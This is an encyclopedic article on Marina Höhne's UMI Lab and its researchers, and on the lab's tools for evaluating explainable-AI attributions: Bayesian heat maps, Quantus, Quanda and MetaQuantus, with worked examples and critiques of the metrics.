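# Marina Höhne's UMI Lab: its researchers, its tools for evaluating explainable AI, and its place in interpretability research

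## The UMI Lab and the researchers who came out of it

The mathematician Marina Höhne founded the Understandable Machine Intelligence Lab, or UMI Lab, at the Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin) in 2020 and later took it with her to Potsdam. The lab works on explainable AI (XAI), the study of methods that show people why a machine-learning model produces its outputs. Its best-known products are Quantus, a software library that scores explanations, and MetaQuantus, a method for testing those scores. Four younger researchers, Anna Hedström, Kirill Bykov, Laura Kopf and Dilyara Bareeva, did much of the lab's work.

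An image classifier, one example of what the field studies, is a neural network that takes in the pixels of a photograph and scores each of its possible labels, such as "horse" or "car". The Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data (BIFOLD), a research centre at TU Berlin, describes a well-known failure of such a system in *Reflections on ten years of AI research and a look ahead*. Researchers discovered that certain classifiers recognised horses by a source tag that appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures. The classifier no longer recognised the horse without the tag, and pasting the tag onto a picture of a car changed its output from "car" to "horse". An attribution can expose this kind of fault by giving each pixel a number for its importance to one output. Researchers usually draw these numbers as a heat map, which in this case would highlight the tag.

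A heat map is harder to check than to produce, because explanations usually lack a ground truth, a known correct answer to compare them with. A photograph of a horse comes with a label, so anyone can count the classifier's errors, but no label states which pixels the network relied on. In *Explaining4.0*, the final report on the lab's grant, Höhne calls this a fundamental unsolved problem. An attribution also shows only which pixels mattered, not what the network computed from them. The classifier contains many neurons, units that each output a number (the activation) for a given image. One might respond to manes and another to printed lettering. Mechanistic interpretability research explains a network through its internal parts and the computations they carry out. In a 2025 survey for the BlackboxNLP workshop, Nils Feldhus and Laura Kopf count neurons and attention heads among those parts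 in language models. The UMI Lab began with heat maps and moved towards studying neurons over the following years.

### How the lab began

Höhne earned a master's degree in technomathematics in 2012, then worked on the control of artificial limbs for two years at the prosthetics maker Ottobock in Vienna. According to BIFOLD's *Prof. Dr. Marina Marie-Claire Höhne (Née Vidovic)*, she completed a doctorate at TU Berlin in 2017, took a year's leave after her child was born, and returned in 2018 as a postdoctoral researcher. She worked in the machine learning group of Klaus-Robert Müller, whose lectures had first drawn her to the subject.

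TU Berlin was already a centre for work on attribution. In 2015 researchers there and at Berlin's Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) had developed layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Fraunhofer HHI's *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains* describes as the first method to explain neural networks' decisions systematically. LRP works backwards through the network from the output score. At each layer it divides each unit's share of the score among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions, until the whole score is distributed across the pixels.

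Höhne funded a separate group through a 2019 call from the German Federal Ministry of Education and Research, which wanted to increase the number of qualified women in AI research in Germany and their long-term influence. She applied soon after her leave and won two million euros over four years, she recalled in BIFOLD's interview *Intelligent machines also need control* (2021). The interview dates her leadership of the group from February 2020, while her final report gives the official project period as 1 September 2020 to 31 December 2024. The report also lists total costs of 657,346 euros, mostly for staff. It names the University of Potsdam and its partner institute as the lead institution, so the lower figure may cover only the years after the move there, but Höhne does not explain the difference.

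Twenty people, all men, applied for the lab's three doctoral positions. Höhne then advertised on Twitter, where around 70,000 people read the post, and she eventually appointed two women and one man. By November 2021 the team had three doctoral researchers and four student assistants.

Höhne told BIFOLD that she wanted a "holistic understanding" of a model's behaviour. Existing methods could show whether a dog's nose or ear had mattered to a classification, but no single method explained how the model behaved as a whole. With medicine and autonomous driving in mind, she said, "We need to know how the model behaves before we use it". A heat map explains one decision after the model has made it, and even a large set of heat maps may miss the case in which the model fails. The grant project, Explaining 4.0, therefore set out to develop "global" methods, which describe what a network has learned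 across many inputs.

### Heat maps that show uncertainty

The group's early work nonetheless started from the single heat map, and asked how far a user should trust it. An ordinary network has one fixed set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and so it yields one map per image. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over weights instead: many possible settings, some more probable than others in light of the training data. Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *How Much Can I Trust You?*, carried this uncertainty over to the explanation. They draw a number of weight settings W₁, …, W_M from the distribution, each of which amounts to a slightly different version of the model. For an image x they compute an LRP heat map R(x; W) with every version. Then they pool the maps by taking, separately for each pixel, a chosen percentile α of the M values:

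B-LRP_α(x) = percentile_α { R(x; W₁), …, R(x; W_M) }

If a pixel has a positive value at the 5th percentile, it is positive in 95% of the sampled maps, which is good evidence that the model relies on it. A 5th-percentile map is therefore cautious, while a 95th-percentile map also includes pixels that mattered to only a few versions of the model.

The method can use ordinary networks, so nobody has to train a Bayesian network from scratch. Many ordinary networks are trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training. Leaving dropout on afterwards makes every run a slightly different model, and these runs can be used in place of samples from the distribution. With a widely used image classifier, standard LRP marked both a castle and a gas lamppost in front of it as relevant to the label "castle". The 5th-percentile map still marked the castle as relevant, but not the lamppost.

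Bykov and colleagues also ran a numerical test called pixel-flipping, which deletes pixels in order of their supposed importance and measures how quickly the score for the correct label falls. They used 1,000 handwritten digits and 300 photographs, with 100 sampled models for each photograph. The cautious maps identified the most important pixels more accurately than standard LRP, especially over roughly the first 12% of deletions, but their caution made them worse at finding pixels of moderate importance.

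A follow-up by Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*, extended the idea from LRP to other attribution methods and gave the cautious and inclusive maps the names "intersection" and "union". It also contains a small but useful mathematical result. For several common attribution methods, the average of the sampled maps equals the explanation of the averaged prediction:

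T[E(f_W)](x) = E(T[f_W](x))

Here f_W is the network with weights W, T is the attribution method and E is the average over weights. The equation holds because these methods rest on derivatives, and the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives. A researcher can therefore explain the sampled models one at a time, without keeping them all in memory. However, the average can hide differences between the sampled maps. When the team grouped the maps for one picture of trousers, they found seven clusters, which they interpreted as different strategies for reaching the same answer.

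To test the maps, they pasted handwritten digits onto random photographs, so that only the digit carried information about the label. They scored each map on how well its ranking of pixels separated the digit from the background (0.5 is chance) and on how much of its positive relevance fell on the digit. For a network with dropout, the ordinary map scored 0.53 and 92%. The union map scored 0.86 and 87%, so it covered the digit far better but placed more of its relevance outside it. The intersection map scored 0.17 and 99%. It left most of the digit unmarked, but almost everything it marked was on the digit. They call the intersection map overwhelmingly the best on the second measure, which is too strong. When they sampled models with the Laplace approximation instead, it scored 78%, against 85% for the ordinary map, and its results varied enormously from image to image.

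The medical experiment used 22,302 image patches from 200 lung cancer cases at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Agreement between the heat maps and pathologists' markings rose from 0.65 for the ordinary map to 0.72 for the most inclusive one, a modest gain compared with the standard deviation of about 0.17 between images. Höhne suggested to BIFOLD that cautious maps could speed up diagnosis and inclusive ones could help screening programmes avoid missing tumours. Both uses are plausible, but the experiment didn't test how pathologists perform when using the maps.

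Bykov and colleagues also examined the horse images in the same paper. The tag kept its high relevance in the 5th-percentile map, so nearly all sampled versions of the model relied on it, and they could rule out a chance error in a single map. The case also shows a weakness in how they scored their maps elsewhere. A test that gives higher scores for relevance on the object would lower this map's score for highlighting the tag, even though the model used the tag.

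Hedström and Bykov later shared first authorship of the NoiseGrad paper, presented at the AAAI conference in 2022. NoiseGrad adds random noise to the weights of an ordinary network to make its explanations more robust.

### The move to Potsdam

On 1 November 2022 Höhne became professor of Digital Bioeconomy at the University of Potsdam, in a joint appointment with the Leibniz Institute for Agricultural Engineering and Bioeconomy (ATB), according to the Brandenburg Ministry of Science, Research and Culture's *Verstärkung für drei Brandenburger Hochschulen* (2022). She heads ATB's Data Science in Bioeconomy department. The professorship was in computer science for farming, food processing and the use of biological materials. The University of Potsdam's *Full Professorship (W 3) for Digital Bioeconomy* lists machine learning, computer vision and sensor networks among the specialisms of interest,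 but not explainable AI. Höhne said she took the job for the chance to combine basic research with animal welfare and environmental and climate protection. Three doctoral students and the lab's student assistants were due to follow her in January 2023, according to ATB's *Boost for Data Science in the Bioeconomy*.

Her publications have since moved toward the subjects in the job description. Of the ten most recent journal articles listed in ATB's *Prof. Dr. Marina Höhne*, six deal with plants, crops or fermentation, two with climate and weather, and two with explanation methods themselves. One of those last two is the Bayesian paper of 2021, which was not published in a journal until September 2025. The three articles dated 2026 or later are all agricultural, covering how to track leaves in images of growing plants, predict the microbes that live in seeds, and classify the moisture of produce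 after harvest. Her conference work from the same period includes studies of edible insects and coffee authenticity.

She still works on explainable AI. The list of conference papers includes two at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, and one from 2026 on reducing the computation that explanations require. Several of the agricultural projects also use explanation methods to check a model. But most of her journal papers are now on agriculture, and people who work elsewhere are continuing much of the lab's original research.

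### Four careers and shared credit

The details about Bykov in the table below come from the Explainable Machine Learning Group's *Kirill Bykov*, and those about Bareeva from her own account of her career, *Dilyara Bareeva*. Kopf's details come from TU Berlin's *Laura Kopf* and BIFOLD's *Laura Kopf*, and Hedström's from ATB's *Doktorand Anna Hedström*. Among the papers named, INVERT, CoSy and PRISM concern short descriptions of what a neuron responds to. DORA looks for neurons that behave unlike the rest of their layer, *Gradient Slingshots* shows how to manipulate pictures of what a neuron responds to, and Quanda scores methods that trace an output back to training examples.

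| Researcher | In or near the lab | Supervisors | Main papers | Latest documented post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Hedström | Doctoral researcher in Höhne's department at ATB; joint papers 2021–2025 | ATB names none | NoiseGrad, Quantus, MetaQuantus | Doctoral researcher, ATB (papers to 2025) |
| Kirill Bykov | Doctorate at TU Berlin; joint papers 2020–2025 | Müller and Höhne | Bayesian heat maps, NoiseGrad, DORA, INVERT | Postdoctoral researcher in Zeynep Akata's group, Technical University of Munich and Helmholtz Munich |
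| Laura Kopf | Co-author since 2023, before finishing her master's degree at Potsdam in 2024 | TU Berlin and BIFOLD name none | CoSy, PRISM | Doctoral candidate, TU Berlin (since 2024); research associate, BIFOLD |
| Dilyara Bareeva | Began her research on explainability at the lab; joint papers 2022–2025 | Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek, for her present doctorate | Quantus (co-author), *Gradient Slingshots*, Quanda | Doctoral candidate, Fraunhofer HHI |

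The lab shares credit for nearly all of this. Müller co-supervised Bykov and co-wrote both Bayesian papers. Samek and Lapuschkin, of Fraunhofer HHI, co-wrote Quantus and MetaQuantus, and Lapuschkin also co-wrote CoSy. The CoSy paper lists its first author, Kopf, under TU Berlin and BIFOLD, not the UMI Lab. Höhne counts Quanda among the results of her project, but she is not one of its seven authors, who include Bareeva and Hedström, with Samek and Lapuschkin listed last. The same people move between TU Berlin, BIFOLD, Fraunhofer HHI and Potsdam, often while working on the same line of papers, so a tool credited to the lab is usually the joint work of two or three of these institutions.

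## Quantus: scoring the quality of an explanation

Without ground truth, researchers who proposed a new attribution method could argue for it by printing a few heat maps for readers to judge by eye or by devising their own numerical test. *Quantus* (Hedström, Weber et al., 2023) criticises both practices. People are unreliable judges of explanations. A heat map that marks the horse looks right to most viewers, but it would be wrong for the classifier that relied on the source tag. Researchers' own tests differ in their settings and data preparation, which can produce contradictory results. Hedström and colleagues feared that one-sided testing would hurt the field's credibility over time.

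They built Quantus, a free Python library that gathers published tests of explanations. The user supplies a trained network, a batch of inputs with their labels, and the attributions to test. Each metric then takes a line or two of code to run, so a researcher can run many tests on the same heat maps. The team submitted the paper in February 2022, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published it in January 2023.

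### Six groups of metrics

Hedström and colleagues sorted the metrics into six groups by the property they measure. The last column of the table counts the metrics listed for version 0.6.0 on the *Quantus* page of PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python packages.

| Group | What a good explanation should do | Metrics in the 2023 paper | Metrics in version 0.6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
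| Faithfulness | The parts of the input with high attributions should affect the model's output more than the rest. | 9 | 12 |
| Robustness | The explanation should stay about the same when the input changes slightly and the output hardly moves. | 4 | 8 |
| Localisation | The attribution should fall inside a region of interest, such as the outline of the object. | 6 | 7 |
| Complexity | A few parts of the input should carry most of the explanation. | 3 | 3 |
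| Randomisation | The explanation should change when someone scrambles the model's weights or the labels. | 2 | 4 |
| Axiomatic | The explanation should obey a fixed rule, for example that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and for a blank one. | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 37 |

The paper compares Quantus's 27 metrics with two in Captum, two in AIX360 and one in TorchRay. Those libraries mainly generate explanations, so the comparison favors Quantus. *Benchmarking eXplainable AI*, a survey by Le, Nauta and colleagues for the 2023 IJCAI conference, found 12 toolkits made purely for evaluation, a few of them older than Quantus. Quantus covered six of the survey's twelve criteria for a good explanation, more than any other toolkit.

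A high score in one group of metrics is not evidence of a high score in another. A map that highlights the source tag on the horse images, for example, can be faithful but score badly on localisation. According to a disclaimer on the library's PyPI page, the researchers who invented the metrics have not verified its versions of them, and a metric may not measure what its inventor intended. The disclaimer's example is the use of entropy, which measures how evenly the attribution is spread, as a stand-in for complexity.

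### Pixel-flipping, step by step

Pixel-flipping, which Bykov and colleagues had used on their Bayesian heat maps, belongs to the faithfulness group. In its general form it works as follows:

1. Sort the pixels by attribution, highest first, and divide them into blocks of equal size.
2. Replace the first block with something uninformative, such as black or random noise. Run the network again and record its score for the label.
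3. Replace the second block as well, then the third, and continue until none of the original image is left.
4. Plot the recorded scores and measure the area under the curve.

If the explanation is faithful, the first blocks contain the pixels the network relied on, so the score drops early and the area is small. The second step is the difficult one, because no replacement is completely uninformative.

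An invented example with two input values shows the problem. A model computes the score 2a − 3b, and the input is a = 1 and b = 0.4, so the score is 0.8. Explanation A ranks a as the more important value, and explanation B ranks b first. Replacing the first-ranked value with 0 lowers the score to 0 − 1.2 = −1.2 under A but raises it to 2 − 0 = 2 under B, so A looks more faithful. Replacing it with 1 instead leaves the score at 0.8 under A, because a was already 1, but lowers it to 2 − 3 = −1 under B. Now B looks more faithful, although the model, the input and both explanations are unchanged.

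For any replacement value r, the score falls by 2(1 − r) under A and by 3(r − 0.4) under B. The two drops are equal at r = 0.64, so the test rates A better when r is below that and B better when it is above. A second step can't distinguish them, because by then both values equal r under either explanation. How much a or b matters depends on the value it is compared with, and the formula for the score doesn't specify that value.

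Painting pixels black in a real image changes nothing where the background is already black, just as replacing a with 1 changed nothing above. Hedström and colleagues wrote that practitioners knew how strongly such choices affect the outcome, but that nobody had yet acknowledged it publicly. They therefore built warnings and checks into the library and let users supply their own replacement function. Quantus can also rerun a test under several settings to show whether the ranking of explanation methods stays the same.

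### Choosing the settings to choose the winner

In *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) tested how much a researcher could gain by picking the settings deliberately. They compared three attribution methods, LRP, Saliency and Kernel SHAP. Saliency measures how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in each pixel. Kernel SHAP repeatedly masks parts of the input and uses a rule from game theory to divide the credit among those parts. The score was the area under the pixel-flipping curve, where lower is better.

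On handwritten digits, Saliency ranked first with 20.23 when the replacement was random noise, ahead of Kernel SHAP at 23.94 and LRP at 25.19. LRP ranked first with 19.31 when the replacement was blurring, ahead of Saliency at 22.96. Both replacements are common in published work, so a reader would have no reason to question either choice.

Wickstrøm and colleagues then treated manipulation as a search problem. They listed settings that a reviewer would accept: three block sizes, three replacements (two kinds of noise, and blurring), and normalised or unnormalised attributions. That makes 18 combinations. For each method in turn they looked for the combination that favoured it most over its two rivals. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of small chest X-rays, they could make any of the three win:

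| Settings | LRP | Saliency | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | **21.31** | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chosen to favour LRP | **43.53** | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Chosen to favour Saliency | 25.86 | **19.61** | 19.99 |
| Chosen to favour Kernel SHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | **19.55** |

The scores can be compared only within each row, because smaller blocks mean more steps, and an area summed over more steps is larger for every method. This also weakens another of their results, in which they tuned the settings for one method alone and cut LRP's score on the digits from 25.20 to 7.86. Some of that improvement may come from using larger blocks.

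The manipulation did not always change which method scored best. On ImageNet photographs and pictures of clothing, Saliency had the best score whichever method the search favoured, although its lead over Kernel SHAP on ImageNet shrank to 74.21 against 74.66. Localisation metrics are harder to manipulate this way because they usually have one setting or none, whereas faithfulness metrics have at least three.

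As a partial remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the Mean Resilience Rank. It ranks the methods under every acceptable combination of settings and averages the ranks:

MRR(m) = (1/|A|) · Σ_{a ∈ A} rank_a(m) / M

A is the set of acceptable combinations, M is the number of methods, and rank_a(m) runs from 0 for the best method to M − 1 for the worst. Over all four datasets, LRP came first with 0.29, just ahead of Kernel SHAP with 0.31. Saliency came last with 0.41, although it had won on three of the four under the ordinary settings. The ranks of Saliency and Kernel SHAP varied by about 0.3 from setting to setting, so the order is very uncertain. The remedy also takes a lot of computation, someone still has to decide which settings belong in A, and adding another method can change the ranks of the others.

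Changing the faithfulness metric can also change how explanations rank. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that, among three such criteria, no two always produce the same ranking. The lab addressed such conflicts in MetaQuantus.

### One metric, four sets of numbers

Researchers can get different results without choosing any settings at all, if they use different software. Le and colleagues tested this with infidelity, the metric that appeared in the most toolkits. Infidelity starts from the idea that attributions should predict what happens when the input changes. For an input x, a model f, an explanation Φ and a random change I, it is

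INFD = E[ ( Iᵀ Φ(f, x) − ( f(x) − f(x − I) ) )² ]

The first term is the change in output that the attributions predict, and the second is the actual change. The metric averages the squared gap over many random changes, so a lower score is better. Le and colleagues used three methods to explain the classification of one handwritten digit. They scored the explanations with the inventors' original code and with three toolkits, all on default settings.

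| Software | Integrated Gradients | GradientShap | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code | 1.21 | 1.56 | 10.02 |
| Quantus | 24,780 | 25,635 | 5,356,752 |
| Captum | 5,735 | 7,098 | 7,423 |
| InterpretDL | 2.36 | 3.19 | 13.81 |

Le and colleagues attribute the differences to the kind of random change that each toolkit applies by default. All four toolkits ranked the methods in the same order, but the size of the gaps between scores differed. Saliency's score was about 216 times that of Integrated Gradients in Quantus and only 1.3 times in Captum. They conclude that scores from different toolkits are not comparable, but that comparisons within one toolkit are still useful. One counterexample is enough to establish the first claim. The second rests on a single digit and three methods, and the experiments by Wickstrøm and colleagues give reason to doubt it wherever users can choose the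 settings.

The survey asks researchers to report the toolkit, its version and every setting along with the score. The PyPI page includes a disclaimer that a metric in Quantus may differ from the original, and a request that users note the version they ran. Wickstrøm and colleagues later suggested an open database of standardised results, built with tools such as Quantus, which would make it easier to see which scores are comparable.

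*Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues, 2026), a later survey with one author in common, reports that nominally identical attribution methods can give substantially different explanations in different toolkits. Two teams might therefore disagree about a method's quality because their toolkits had given them different heat maps to score.

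### Who uses it

Despite their findings, Le and colleagues called Quantus the most obvious choice for most developers of explanation methods, and the library's following has grown since. It had 271 stars on GitHub when they compiled their survey around December 2022. In December 2025, Peter and colleagues counted 631 stars and 83 forks (users' own copies of the code), the most of the six toolkits they compared. The library had last been updated in July 2025. The Ecosyste.ms index entry *quantus*, from about October 2025, lists 26 releases and 23 code contributors. A star is only a bookmark, so these figures are a better measure of interest than of use. Quantus also has far fewer stars than Captum, which already had about 3,600 at the time of the first survey.

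*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino et al., 2026), from the Polytechnic of Porto, uses five Quantus metrics to compare explanation methods on 32 spreadsheet-style datasets. One method, feature ablation, replaces each input value in turn and records how much the output changes. Its average faithfulness score was between 0.79 and 0.99 at every level of model performance, compared with 0.21 to 0.57 for Kernel SHAP. But the faithfulness metric also replaces values and measures how the output changes, and Pereira and colleagues suspect that this similarity inflated feature ablation's score. Selectivity, a second faithfulness metric, barely distinguished the methods. Quantus offers it only for images, so the team had to reformat each row of data as an image.

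They conclude that the quality of an explanation depends more on how complex the dataset is than on how well the model performs. Their strongest evidence is a correlation of 0.71 between the number of input values and the complexity score. Part of this correlation comes from the metric itself, because its maximum rises with the number of values.

Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, used Quantus to promote a new method, probably the main use its makers had in mind. Neither belongs to the UMI Lab, though Zimmermann works at TU Berlin, where the lab began. They split a trained network into two simpler ones whose difference reproduces the original output, and draw heat maps from the parts. They report better results "across all Quantus saliency metric categories", but their main comparison covers faithfulness, robustness and localisation, three of the six groups. For one of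 their two networks, four variants of the new method hold the four best scores, and an older method, LayerCAM, scores best on both pixel-flipping measures. A reader who saw only the summary would miss this, but Zimmermann and Loho ran several metrics and printed all the scores, so anyone can check the claim.

Other researchers have built on the library or borrowed its categories. Peter and colleagues report that XTSC-Bench, a toolkit for explanations of time series such as heart recordings, takes all its metrics from Quantus, and that none of them was designed for time series. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of models that combine several types of data, uses Quantus's six groups in its classification of evaluation methods. *NObSP* (2026) cites Quantus and uses two metrics included in it, but for some image explanations it deletes whole regions because single pixels are too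 fine. *XAI-Units* (2025), which presents a competing toolkit, names Quantus as one of the two most popular toolkits and notes that it comes without datasets.

The lab has also worked with Quantus itself, though this is little evidence of outside demand. Philine Bommer, a co-author of the MetaQuantus paper, led work on a guide to choosing explanation methods in climate science, which Pereira and colleagues describe as a practical tutorial on Quantus. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025), partly funded by Höhne's Explaining 4.0 grant, added another measure, QGE, to the library.

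### Quanda: the same idea for training examples

Quantus scores explanations that point to parts of an input. Training data attribution instead gives each training example a number for its influence on one output. If a classifier labels a photograph a gazelle, the method might return the ten training pictures that most influenced that label. Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues (2024) found that the evaluation of these methods had the same problem Quantus was meant to fix, with scattered tests and results that nobody could compare. They name Quantus as a major inspiration for *quanda*, their toolkit for evaluating training data attribution.

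Training data attribution has one advantage over heat maps, which is that a ground truth often exists in principle. One can measure how much an example mattered by removing it, retraining the model and seeing what changes. In practice, this takes a lot of computing, and the results are noisy because two training runs on the same data already produce somewhat different models. Quanda therefore offers three kinds of metric.

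Ground-truth metrics do the retraining, but on a limited number of subsets. The linear datamodeling score draws m random subsets D′₁, …, D′_m of the training data and trains a model on each. It then compares two lists for a test example z:

LDS(τ, z) = ρ( { Σ_{i ∈ D′_j} τ_i }, { f(z; D′_j) } ), for j = 1, …, m

Here τ_i is the influence the method assigns to training example i, and f(z; D′_j) is the output of the model trained on subset j. ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both lists have the same order. A good method predicts which subsets will lead to a high output. The sum assumes that influences are additive, which may not hold for real networks.

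A second kind of metric tests whether the attributions help with a practical task, such as finding mislabelled examples. For these metrics, Bareeva and colleagues alter the training data so that the correct answer is known. In one demonstration they put a yellow box on 20% of the training pictures of pomegranates, much like the source tag on the horses. The method should then trace a prediction that depends on the box back to the marked pictures. Since a model may not have learned to rely on the box, users can exclude test images on which the box probably had no effect. In another test they gave 30% of the images wrong labels and measured how quickly each method found the mislabelled images.

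The remaining metrics are heuristics, similar to the randomisation group in Quantus. One scrambles the model's weights and checks that the attributions change. Another checks that the method doesn't return the same few training examples for every test image. A method can pass both and still be wrong about influence, so they are most useful for ruling out bad methods.

Quanda also includes ready-made benchmarks, which Quantus lacks. The PyPI page for *quanda* lists seven, all built on handwritten digits, which bundle the altered data with a trained model so that different teams can run exactly the same test. The first version concentrated on image classification and on explaining a single trained model. This puts methods such as TRAK at a disadvantage, because TRAK was designed to average over several models and loses quality with one. Bareeva and colleagues also restricted two other methods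 to the network's last layer to save computing time. Because their demonstration used cut-down versions of these three methods, a low score for any of them may reflect those restrictions.

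## MetaQuantus: testing the scores themselves

Two metrics for the same property can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. In *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) trained a network on handwritten digits pasted onto small photographs and explained its outputs with three attribution methods: Gradient, Integrated Gradients and GradientShap. They measured faithfulness with both pixel-flipping and Faithfulness Correlation. The latter replaces random sets of pixels and correlates the resulting drops in output with the total attribution of the replaced pixels. Gradient ranked first on one metric and last on the other.

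A researcher who ran only one of the two would have had no reason to doubt the result. The team built MetaQuantus, a free Python package that runs on top of Quantus, to find out which metrics can be trusted. They call this meta-evaluation.

### What can be checked without ground truth

Explanations have no ground truth, so nobody knows the correct score for a metric to give them. Hedström and colleagues call this the Challenge of Unverifiability. It means that researchers cannot directly check a metric's validity, or whether it measures what it is supposed to.

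Researchers can still check a metric's reliability, which is whether it gives consistent results under consistent conditions. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too high is reliable but not valid. Its owner can test its reliability by stepping on it several times, without knowing their true weight. If the readings differ from one weighing to the next, the owner can't rely on the scale.

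MetaQuantus tests a metric by changing only the image or the network's weights, then running the network again to see whether the predicted label changes. If the label stays the same, the change counts as minor, and the metric's scores should hold steady (noise resilience). If the label is different, the change counts as disruptive, and the scores should shift (adversary reactivity).

### The algorithm

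1. Take a metric, a set of N images and L attribution methods, and score every explanation.
2. Add random noise to the images, or multiply the network's weights by random numbers close to 1. Produce new explanations and score them again. Repeat this K times.
3. Compare the old and new scores with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired numbers have shifted in one direction. It gives a p-value between 0 and 1, and a low value is evidence of a shift. Average the K p-values.
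4. Compare how the metric ranks the explanations before and after the noise.
5. Do all this once with minor noise and once with disruptive noise, which gives four numbers. Their average is the final score.

In the paper's examples, minor noise changes each pixel by at most 0.001 and disruptive noise by up to 1. For the weights, the spread of the random multipliers is 0.001 or 2. The four numbers all run from 0 to 1, with higher values better:

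| | Minor noise | Disruptive noise |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Average p-value | 1 minus the average p-value |
| Rankings | Share of cases in which an attribution method keeps exactly the same rank | Share of cases in which an explanation scores worse after the disruption |

Suppose a metric ranks three methods 2, 1, 3 for one image, and minor noise changes the order to 1, 2, 3. Only the third method keeps its rank, so the image contributes one third to the ranking number.

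In one of its two tests on ImageNet photographs, pixel-flipping scored 0.515 and 1.000 in the first row of the table and 0.719 and 0.863 in the second. Its final score for that test was

(0.515 + 1.000 + 0.719 + 0.863) / 4 = 0.774

The other test gave about 0.62. Averaging the image and weight tests gives pixel-flipping 0.698 on ImageNet.

### How ten metrics did

Hedström and colleagues tested two metrics from each group in Quantus except the axiomatic one, which they considered too ambiguous to test. They used 1,024 handwritten digits, 1,024 pictures of clothing, 384 digits pasted onto photographs and 206 ImageNet photographs. They repeated the noise five times in each run and averaged three runs. The table gives the average of the image and weight tests for the three smaller datasets.

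| Metric | What it measures | Digits | Clothing | Digits on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparseness | How unequally the attribution is spread over the pixels | 0.558 | 0.536 | 0.616 |
| Complexity | The entropy of the attribution | 0.521 | 0.516 | 0.541 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | Match between attributions and falls in the output | 0.540 | 0.530 | 0.562 |
| Pixel-flipping | How fast the output falls as the top pixels go | 0.626 | 0.611 | 0.604 |
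| Pointing-Game | Whether the top pixel lies in a box around the object | 0.586 | 0.583 | 0.687 |
| Relevance Mass Accuracy | Share of the attribution inside the box | 0.552 | 0.538 | 0.621 |
| Random Logit | Change in the explanation when it is for another label | 0.666 | 0.689 | 0.713 |
| Model Parameter Randomisation Test | Change in the explanation when the weights are scrambled | 0.583 | 0.570 | 0.657 |
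| Max-Sensitivity | Largest change in the explanation after a small change to the image | 0.649 | 0.639 | 0.637 |
| Local Lipschitz Estimate | The same, relative to the size of the change to the image | 0.741 | 0.710 | 0.697 |

No metric scored close to 1. Within each group, the same metric scored highest on all three datasets, which suggests that the scores reflect something stable about the metrics. Pixel-flipping also scored higher than Faithfulness Correlation on ImageNet, by 0.698 to 0.480.

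The faithfulness metrics did badly because minor noise changed how they ranked attribution methods, even though it left the prediction intact. On the plain digits, a method kept its rank in only 19% of cases under Faithfulness Correlation and about 30% under pixel-flipping. Ranking the six methods at random would keep about 17% of the ranks, so Faithfulness Correlation was barely better than chance. Under Random Logit, methods kept their rank in 86% to 94% of cases.

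The localisation metrics had the opposite fault and hardly reacted to disruption. In one of the two tests on the plain digits, Pointing-Game scored 0.000 on both disruptive-noise measures. Hedström and colleagues suggest that the boxes are too large. On the digits and the clothing, a box covers about 35% of the picture and sometimes as much as 64%, so even a scattered heat map will often have its top pixel inside. They point to the better results for digits on photographs, where the box covers only 25%. However, in the test where Pointing-Game had scored zero, it reached only 0.013 and 0.001 with the smaller boxes, and its improvement came from the other test. Relevance Mass Accuracy improved more, from 0.071 to 0.306 on the first measure. Box size may explain part of the problem, but the datasets also differ in their backgrounds and networks.

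The team repeated the localisation tests on two vision transformers, a newer type of network, and found much the same pattern as on an older design. They also found that metrics from the same group have similar strengths and weaknesses on average, though the correlations varied greatly. Even two metrics that share a weakness can rank explanations differently.

### How far to trust the final score

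Hedström and colleagues checked MetaQuantus with two deliberately useless metrics. One always returned the same scores, whatever the image, network or explanation, so it got perfect marks for steadiness and zero for reacting to disruption. The other returned random numbers and failed on steadiness. Because each metric failed the test it was expected to fail, the team concluded that the two kinds of test complement each other.

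The check also gives a baseline for the final scores, which run from 0 to 1. The constant metric's four numbers, 1, 0, 1 and 0, average 0.5, so a score of 0.55 is close to what a metric can get by ignoring the explanation altogether. Several real metrics scored little better than 0.5, and Faithfulness Correlation scored worse on ImageNet, with 0.480. In its worse test on the digits, Pointing-Game got the same four numbers as the constant metric.

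The use of p-values creates a further problem, which is not among the limitations in the paper's conclusion. If minor noise raises some scores and lowers others at random, with no overall tendency, the p-value is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it averages about 0.5. A steady metric can therefore be expected to get about 0.5 on this part, not 1, and its final score would be about 0.875 even if the other three numbers were perfect. The ImageNet results fit this reasoning, as 15 of the 20 values for this part lie between 0.45 and 0.60, and the mean is 0.50. The constant metric gets 1 only because its scores do not change at all.

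A p-value also measures how consistently the scores shift, not how far. On the digits, Complexity kept every method's rank under minor noise in both tests, but its average p-value in one of them was only 0.009, probably because it calculates entropy exactly, without random sampling. If the noise makes nearly every heat map slightly more spread out, the Wilcoxon test will detect the shift across a thousand images. The same shift would be harder to detect in a metric with much more randomness, so that metric would score better. The team suggests that built-in randomness may help explain why the robustness and randomisation metrics did best, though they consider this randomness a strength.

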